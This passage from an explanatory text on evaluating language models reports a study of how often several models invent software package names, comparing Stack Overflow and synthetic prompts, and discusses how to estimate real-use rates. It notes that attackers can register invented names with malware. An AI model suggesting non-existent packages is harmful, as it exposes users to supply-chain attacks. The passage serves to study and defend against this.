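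| Prompts | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, set 1 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Stack Overflow, set 2 | 1.82 | 2.56 | 3.46 | 3.04 | 4.15 |
| Synthetic, set 1 | 5.37 | 4.56 | 3.79 | 5.37 | 4.97 |
| Synthetic, set 2 | 6.28 | 5.13 | 4.19 | 6.15 | 5.70 |

Every model invented names at a higher rate on both synthetic sets than on either Stack Overflow set. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates on the synthetic sets were more than three times as high.

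Churilov suggests that the synthetic prompts drift away from the training distribution. The study didn't measure how far they drift, and they may simply ask for more specialised code. Churilov also concludes that the curated questions give a lower bound on how often models invent names in real use. That follows only if users' requests are at least as likely as the curated questions to lead to invented names. People wrote the Stack Overflow questions for other programmers, and what they type into a chatbot may differ from both sets. A tester would need real coding conversations, like those OpenAI replayed, to estimate the rate in real use.

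The synthetic prompts are still useful for finding names that an attacker might exploit. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries had since removed. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware.

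Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, combine real and artificial prompts to get the strengths of both. They start with real users' questions, keeping the messy wording, then add experts' questions about situations that users rarely raise and synthetic prompts to fill the remaining gaps. A tester who labels each prompt with its source can still estimate the failure rate in use from the users' questions, provided those questions are a representative sample. In the package study, a tester could check which of the names found with synthetic prompts also appear in replies to real users.
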